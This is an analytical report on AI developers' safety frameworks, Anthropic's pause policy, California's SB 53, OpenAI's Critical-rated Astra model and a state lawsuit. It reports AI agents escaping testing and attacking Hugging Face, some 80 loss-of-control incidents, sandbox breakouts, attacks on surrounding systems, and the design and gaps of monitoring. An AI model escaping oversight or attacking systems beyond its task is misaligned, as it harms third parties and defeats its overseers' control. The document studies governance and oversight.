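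Suppose staff decide in advance that solving 60 of 100 hacking tasks would indicate a High model, and a new model solves 64. The group still doesn't have to call it High. OpenAI describes the verdict as a "holistic judgment", so the group could order more tests or conclude that the tasks were too easy. This discretion is reasonable because tests only approximate the danger, but an outsider who knew both numbers still couldn't tell what the company had to do next. The group also isn't independent, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair and can decide without it.

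The safeguards for a High model mostly have to be ready before release. Those for a Critical model have to be ready during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is already dangerous on the company's own network.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company defined AI Safety Levels, which set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The summary of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

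Anthropic's policy did constrain the company once, in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people who had basic scientific training to make weapons, so it released the model with the stricter level 3 protections. It did not have to pause because those protections were ready.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the earlier versions, using the policy's own account of the changes (Anthropic, 2026).

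| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Anthropic keeps the risk from its own models acceptable, or does not train or deploy them | Anthropic lists safeguards it expects to achieve alone, and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry |
| Duty to pause or delay | Applies whenever the required safeguards are not ready | Applies if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors can show strong safety measures and Anthropic cannot yet match them |
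| Behaviour of competitors | Makes no difference | Decides whether the duty to delay applies |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific controls for each level | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, with no fixed list |

The new duty to delay covers only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. If Anthropic and two rivals were each about to finish such a model, and one rival had poor safeguards, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would have no significant lead and not all of its competitors would be safe. A pause promise was supposed to matter in this kind of race. The duty that comes with a lead also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has one. Anthropic judges all of this itself, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies.

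Anthropic's policy also separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help an expert team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry have protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections "at least as strong" as level 3 to more kinds of use. It could therefore comply with its policy while deploying such a model with weaker protections than it thinks the industry needs.

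Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of controls for future models too rigid, because nobody knows yet which tests and defences will be adequate. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) presents the new version as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

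OpenAI had given itself a similar exception ten months earlier. It may lower its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than that company. Anthropic sets no equivalent minimum for its safeguards outside its two scenarios.

Critics object that a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment causing alarm. The competitive pressure was also foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, since it already had several strong rivals. If it dropped the promise because of that pressure, rivals and legislators have less reason to rely on its next one.

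Anthropic's argument is strong against an indefinite pause but much weaker against a short one. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer, and it still released its new model. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause for up to, say, three months while it finished a missing safeguard. It deserves credit for changing the text openly and before the old promise bound it, which was better than keeping the old wording and then ignoring it.

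### Risk Reports and roadmaps

Version 3.0 replaces much of the promise with reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significant extra risk. In the report, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This goes further than the earlier policy's requirement to determine whether a model was below a threshold, because Anthropic must also acknowledge if it goes ahead despite a high absolute risk.

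Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, normally receive it afterwards. They must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

Anthropic's rules for outside review are good where they apply. Reviewers get a nearly unredacted report, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish criticism of the company if they leave out confidential details. SaferAI, which scored the previous version of the framework, had found no company that promised evaluators such freedom. But Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, so a heavily redacted report on a slightly weaker model would not need one.

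The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". Version 3.0 describes a goal for Anthropic's own testers to find jailbreaks better than everyone in its bug bounty programmes combined. An outsider could check that by comparing the two groups' findings if Anthropic released them. Another goal is an "eyes on everything" record of all critical AI development work, which only someone inside the company could check.

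Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own grading to know whether it has met the dates in the roadmap. The company promises to report missed goals and keep old roadmaps online, so it would be hard to move a deadline unnoticed. But no independent party appears to have confirmed that it has met the dates so far, and the policy does not require such confirmation. Missing a date would not break any commitment, although Anthropic says it will "strive" not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it.

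The policy also keeps changing. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between April and July 2026, as many as in the previous 29 months. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most versions, but anyone checking a decision made in May 2026 still has to find out which version was in force that week.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

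In April 2025, OpenAI did not yet know what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its rule for cybersecurity was to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified what safeguards and security would be adequate. OpenAI said it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and OpenAI had about 16 months to do so.

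| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes new safeguards and says that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra its first Critical model and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
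| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers |

The first entry comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the last from AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI did not publish a revised framework before it classified Astra as Critical. At the time, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, also found in a report that month that the company had not updated the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revision by the end of November. As of 10 November, its most recently listed safety posts concerned products and particular protections.

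It is less clear that OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI described updating it first as an expectation, and the duty to halt lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. It did not promise to publish those safeguards or put them in the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out stricter requirements for isolating Astra from the internet and monitoring it. OpenAI could argue that these requirements specify adequate safeguards.

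Development never fully halted, because some work on Astra continued under the new controls while other work stayed paused. OpenAI also attributes its two-week training pause to a July attack in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so the pause is weak evidence that the Critical threshold stopped any work. The longer hold on the largest training run is better evidence, since OpenAI linked it to both the attack and the early findings on Astra.

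OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives evidence for both the threat and the safeguards. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert assessment, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took over the computer when the browser opened a single file.

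In a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model, though OpenAI has classifiers and investigators as further safeguards. OpenAI's framework calls for a pass mark for every safeguard, but the announcement does not give the one for this safeguard, so readers cannot tell from it whether 91.5 percent is enough.

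OpenAI also set traps to test whether the models would attack surrounding systems when a hacking task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The fewer tests OpenAI ran, the less Astra's result shows. The tests were also run without the cyber safeguards, so they are evidence of the models' own tendencies rather than of whether the monitoring works.

As described, the new monitoring is a serious control. Detectors examine Astra's activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company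 is unlikely to commit that much computing power just for appearances, but OpenAI had been running the system for weeks at most when it judged Astra ready.

OpenAI also limited what it released. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. A threshold should restrict a launch in this way, and these limits went further than OpenAI's framework strictly spelled out. However, OpenAI chose the standard, tested against it and declared it met within 25 days of announcing that Astra might be Critical. No earlier text set out the standard, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI designed the safeguards to match the danger or to meet the release date.

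Accounts also differ on who does this work at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* described the team as disbanded in July. OpenAI says the team remains. Both accounts could be partly right if staff moved to other teams but kept the same tasks.

By November, OpenAI had described, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and then to customers. The company also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI reports that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. Holding back a model is stronger evidence of a working control than any of the August posts, though OpenAI made that decision under rules it adopted after Astra's release.

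### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI has had two safety frameworks since 28 May 2026, when it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to its existing Preparedness Framework. It wrote the new framework for California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a narrower and weaker version of the old one and lists four differences. The table compares these with the text of both frameworks.

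| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Is the coalition right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical models | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No duty to halt; no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Yes |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" third parties if it thinks a deployment warrants it and testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" | Yes, but the difference is small |
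| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models and judges thresholds and safeguards | Gives recommendations; readers are referred to the Preparedness Framework for details | Mostly |
| Internal models | Includes significant agents used only inside OpenAI | Mainly external models, and internal ones "in some cases" | Yes |

The first difference matters most. OpenAI copied its definition of a Critical cyber model into the new framework almost word for word, under the name "Tier 3", but left out the instruction to halt. The last difference matters too, because the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. The coalition overstates the second difference, since OpenAI could also skip outside testing under the old framework if it decided a model didn't warrant it.

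The new framework covers a broader set of risks than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It includes harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons, and loss of control, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 and treats nuclear weapons there as a subject for research. It also counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than thousands of casualties. Every six months, OpenAI must consider whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must also assess the framework itself every year and publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days. However, the framework sets no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

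In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. On this account, OpenAI has withdrawn nothing, and the newer text only explains how it meets its legal obligations. That description is fair, and the text published for Europe is only a summary of a fuller document. But the instruction to halt is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI does not present as its legal framework.

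### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and handles internal use. The state does not decide what the thresholds or safeguards should be.

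A company breaks the law if it writes "we will test every new model for hacking ability before release" and then releases one untested, but not if it wrote only "we may test". The law requires a company to follow the current version of its framework, but the company can weaken that version before a difficult launch if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so customers and campaign groups can complain but cannot sue under the law. For the largest developers, the penalty matters less than an official finding that they broke their own rules. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

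SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could give the Preparedness Framework some legal force even if OpenAI has named a different document as its legal framework. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading.

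### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to *Fortune*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that the release broke SB 53. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the allegation holds only if the Preparedness Framework counted as its framework under that law at the time.

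In its list of safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that it would "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards protect against harm caused by the model itself rather than by a malicious user. They could include a second AI that monitors the model or a rule that people approve its actions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them.

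OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, although it relied on indirect tests. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

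The text partly supports both sides. The list of safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. But the description of the risk next to it says that models could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it makes sense to read a safeguard in light of the risk it addresses. OpenAI also accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one way to show that a model is safe from misalignment.

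That route still requires evidence. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the relevant way. It separately requires a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in any category, again with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI could have met these requirements with a report that gave the results of its autonomy tests and explained why no further safeguard was needed. An assurance based on indirect tests is a weak substitute for such a report. The watchdog's allegation is therefore plausible on the framework's text, but the clause applies to large-scale internal deployment, so the possible breach lies more in how OpenAI used the model inside the company than in its release to customers.

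No official finding on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation appears to be public. California sued OpenAI in November, but over a different complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Until a court or the attorney general rules on a clause like this one, companies will not know how strictly California interprets ambiguous promises.

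### Whether companies promise less when promises bind

OpenAI's two frameworks are the closest thing to a direct comparison. They define the same danger in nearly the same words, but only the one that OpenAI doesn't present as its legal framework includes a duty to halt. OpenAI says it designed the new legal framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". A lawyer would advise this, because the company could be penalised for breaking any extra promise in that document.

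Anthropic separates its documents in a similar way. In a footnote to version 3.0, it says that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. But the law is a poor explanation for the end of Anthropic's pause promise, because the company cited competition instead and could have kept the promise in its voluntary policy. Companies can also weaken their commitments before such a law exists. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, before California passed SB 53.

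The law has also led to new promises. OpenAI would probably not have included a lower threshold for harm, fixed dates for updates and a section on incident reporting in a voluntary framework at that time. A modest promise with a penalty for breaking it can be worth more than a bold one that the company can reinterpret when it applies. Legal enforcement seems to make companies willing to promise more about procedures, which they know they can follow, but more cautious about promising to stop.

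A legislature could change this by setting a minimum standard. It could require every company to state in its framework what it will do when a model reaches the highest threshold, and to do so before training a model likely to reach it. Every company would then be bound by such a promise, which would answer much of Anthropic's complaint about pausing alone.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one (РБК-Україна, *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*). It wants common rules so that careful companies do not lose business to careless ones. OpenAI published a case for Astra's safeguards two days before release, but it had not first published the standard that the case had to meet. A shared rule would need to set that standard in advance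 and have someone other than the developer judge the proof.

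## OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

OpenAI can rewrite its safety frameworks without anyone's approval, but it has less freedom to change the commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose its restructuring. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the state's written consent, and the state can sue over a breach. Some terms are easy to check, such as the requirement to appoint one more director within a year. The more important terms concern how the company makes safety decisions, and outsiders know little about how OpenAI has carried out those terms.

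### Why two states had a say

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later moved its business into a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it planned to end that control.

A nonprofit has no shareholders who can sue if its directors give away its assets, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting its purpose and its assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). California's law also covers nonprofits registered elsewhere if they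 do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI does both.

Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, described a year-and-a-half investigation in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

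The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, whose holder alone can appoint the corporation's directors.

Bonta set out his conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) dated 27 October, and Jennings announced hers the next day. The coalition Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, counted 20 concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still described the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

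### What OpenAI agreed to

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against the public purpose. The memorandum requires a clause in the charter of OpenAI's public benefit corporation that makes directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when a decision concerns safety or security.

Suppose a new model passes its tests, but investigating one odd result would delay its release by three weeks and cost $500 million in sales. Directors at other companies could weigh that money against the risk. The rule bars OpenAI's directors from doing so, but it allows them to argue that the sales pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, because these arguments are about the mission. The rule restricts only the reasons for a decision, so outsiders who see only that the model went on sale cannot tell whether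 the directors obeyed it.

The rule also applies only to directors. Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI as a company followed the rule before its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the staff who ran the test were not directors, and the rule does not clearly cover decisions that never reached the board.

The nonprofit's board appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. It must also approve some changes in writing, including any change to the mission in the corporation's charter. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the deal, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board. This overlap weakens what would otherwise be a strong check, because in most disputes these directors would have to overrule themselves. Under the memorandum, OpenAI addresses the problem by training them annually on their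 duties to each board. The corporation's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

The Safety and Security Committee has more independence. It belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board. He may attend all of that board's meetings and receives everything its directors receive. But if managers do not tell the directors about an incident, this term does not entitle Kolter to hear about it.

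The committee oversees OpenAI's safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, it could stop a launch even if the Safety Advisory Group found the model ready and the chief executive agreed. Few commitments in OpenAI's own safety framework are as strong.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a test. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not training or testing, and the Hugging Face attack came from models OpenAI had not released. The committee could argue that it can, because its authority expressly covers development. A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation gives it an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security, "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring.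 OpenAI had to send the contract to Bonta but not to publish it, and it has not publicly described the earlier practice either.

The corporation must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, the committee could therefore ask for ten engineers to check management's safety claims, and management could not refuse if the nonprofit's board backed the request.

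California can bring disputes over the memorandum to San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum lists no penalties. It gives rights only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so a member of the public who noticed a breach could do little more than report it to Bonta's office.

### The commitments after a year

| Commitment | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors | For as long as it holds the Class N shares | In force; two directors joined both boards in the first ten months |
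| Corporation's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | From the restructuring | The rule applies; how directors use it is not public |
| Committee's chair stays off the corporation's board | From the restructuring | Kept |
| Committee can halt a release | Already in force before the restructuring | Kolter has testified to two formal requests for a delay |
| Contract on the committee's approval right goes to California | "Promptly" | Not public |
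| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | When it reasonably needs them | No staff dedicated to oversight publicly known as of September |
| Second director who serves only the nonprofit | Late October 2026 | Met on 9 September with the appointment of Paul Christiano |
| Public report on progress toward the mission | At least once a year, with no fixed date | No first report appears to be public |
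| Senior staff available to meet California officials | Every quarter | Not public |
| Notice to California before a change of control or mission | 21 days before the nonprofit consents | No such change publicly known |

Christiano is an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but treats it as the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI timed it to quiet the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a year to make the appointment, so making it late in that period was not a breach. Whatever the motive, the nonprofit gained a director with relevant expertise.

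Delaware required at least two directors, including Kolter, to serve only the nonprofit. California's slightly different wording required "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to do so. If "current" meant already on the board in October 2025, Christiano would not qualify. But his appointment achieves the requirement's purpose, which was to have a second director without a seat on the corporation's board.

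It is unclear whether OpenAI has published its first annual report. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that the report would be due soon, since the restructuring closed in late October 2025. There appears to be no press coverage of one, so OpenAI may be late, or it may have published a report that drew little attention. It might also argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year, which a fixed due date would have ruled out.

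The memorandum specifies little about the report beyond requiring it to be fully public and to "demonstrate" progress toward the mission. OpenAI could probably comply with a report about scientists and teachers who use ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics that would make the report more useful. Its proposals would have OpenAI define a "safety and security" decision, give numbers for the committee's staff and budget, and disclose when the committee heard about security incidents. OpenAI would also explain how it would carry out its charter's promise to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead.

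The memorandum also covers a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds the Class N shares. Its own board can decide to give them up, and most of the board's members also run the corporation. California would get 21 days' notice if the nonprofit intended to consent to a change of control, and could charge the nonprofit for expert advice. The memorandum gives California no veto, but three weeks is long enough to ask a judge to intervene.

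### Two requests for delay

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes him recalling two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's questions or requests for data had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

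This is real evidence, because Kolter was describing actual decisions in court. But the quoted testimony leaves out the names of the models, the dates and length of the delays, and what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The committee had its powers before October 2025, so one or both of the delays may predate the agreements. A two-day delay for a missing document would also be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay for a missing safeguard.

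The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management had little reason to oppose. Blocking the release of a profitable model over the chief executive's objection would be much stronger evidence of independence, but the committee may never have needed to do so.

Almost nothing is public about who does the committee's work. Its members are part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but saw no sign of anyone dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. The committee may well borrow OpenAI's safety staff, who know the models best, but they report to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews. If the committee lacks its own staff, the nonprofit's board is partly to blame,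 because the agreement lets the board demand them.

It is also unknown what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity by agents weeks earlier and continued testing. Either they told the committee and it did not stop the tests, or the committee's oversight of "model development" did not extend to those tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract either. The contract deals with autonomous weapons, so OpenAI would be taking a narrow view of safety if it argued that a contract about the uses of an existing model is a commercial matter. The agreements do not settle the question because they do not define "safety and security".

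OpenAI has answered only a little of this. It has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which is a proper use of the committee but does not show what role it played before the attack. The company did not respond when CalMatters asked in 2025 for details of the safeguards for the Foundation's independence. It does not appear to have replied publicly to Not For Private Gain's report, although Christiano's appointment resolved one of the report's complaints. The coalition has opposed the restructuring from the start and tends to treat missing information as a bad sign. OpenAI could fairly object that few companies publish what their board committees discuss, and that managers would speak less frankly if they did. But it could publish the committee's headcount and the number of models the committee has delayed without revealing any discussion.

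### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, which would also hear any dispute over the memorandum. His office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena in September. The defendants are the corporation and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit meant to control it. The memorandum did not prevent the suit, because it leaves both parties' rights in other litigation untouched.

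Bonta's office bases its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law.

The claim of unfair competition depends heavily on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental models, but deliberately left out or removed the safeguards that its released models have. He also alleges that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, days later. Removing safeguards can be justified, since testers cannot measure what a model can do if it keeps refusing. But a model without safeguards needs better monitoring, so the alleged failure to monitor is more serious.

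Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the complaint makes a more specific allegation, that OpenAI failed to put in place the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for. OpenAI has acknowledged that one kind of monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning, did not run on the evaluations at issue. If the court found that the framework misled the public about monitoring, companies would learn that consumer law can penalise a broken promise even in a voluntary document.

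The nuisance claim could succeed even if everything OpenAI published was accurate. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people, so the state will have to persuade the court that the danger extends well beyond the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

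The most widely quoted allegation is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI itself gave his office the number. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A single incident might be anything from one agent opening a forbidden web page to a group of agents attacking a company for two and a half days. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set, so the public cannot tell how many were serious.

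The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53 or on the memorandum. The caption cites neither, and Bonta does not mention them when he introduces his case. He could still invoke SB 53 later, because California courts let the state use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other laws. He may have preferred consumer law because SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, and the Hugging Face attack caused no harm on that scale. To prove a breach of the memorandum, he would probably need to know what the directors and the committee considered, which is the kind of information he accuses OpenAI of withholding.

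That accusation still has some bearing on the memorandum, in which OpenAI agreed to make senior staff available to Bonta's office every quarter and to provide "timely information about its operations". It is not public whether those meetings took place. If they did, the state either did not learn about the loss-of-control incidents from them or did not get enough detail, since it later issued subpoenas.

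The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, end the alleged nuisance, and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. The law does not fix what counts as one violation, however. If the court instead counted a million customers who had read a misleading statement, the same formula would give $5 billion. The court order could matter more than either sum, because a judge could require specific monitoring and hold OpenAI in contempt if it stopped. Large payments by the Foundation would also have an odd effect, since they would come from charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect.

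The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He listed the company's response to the attack, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and said that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside assessors were starting work inside the company.

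Pusateri's first point somewhat weakens the claim that OpenAI's testing was unusually reckless. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But the point is a poor answer to the claim of deception, because a problem shared by the whole industry does not make OpenAI's assurances true. The improvements since July are relevant to what a judge should order now, but not to whether OpenAI misled anyone before the attack.

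The case has barely begun. The latest public development is Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, in which he repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. There appears to have been no hearing or ruling since then.

### What a court can bring out

OpenAI has published a good deal about the July attack, but it chose what to publish. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He can now ask the judge to order OpenAI to release internal messages, the full list of incidents and the records of what the monitors covered.

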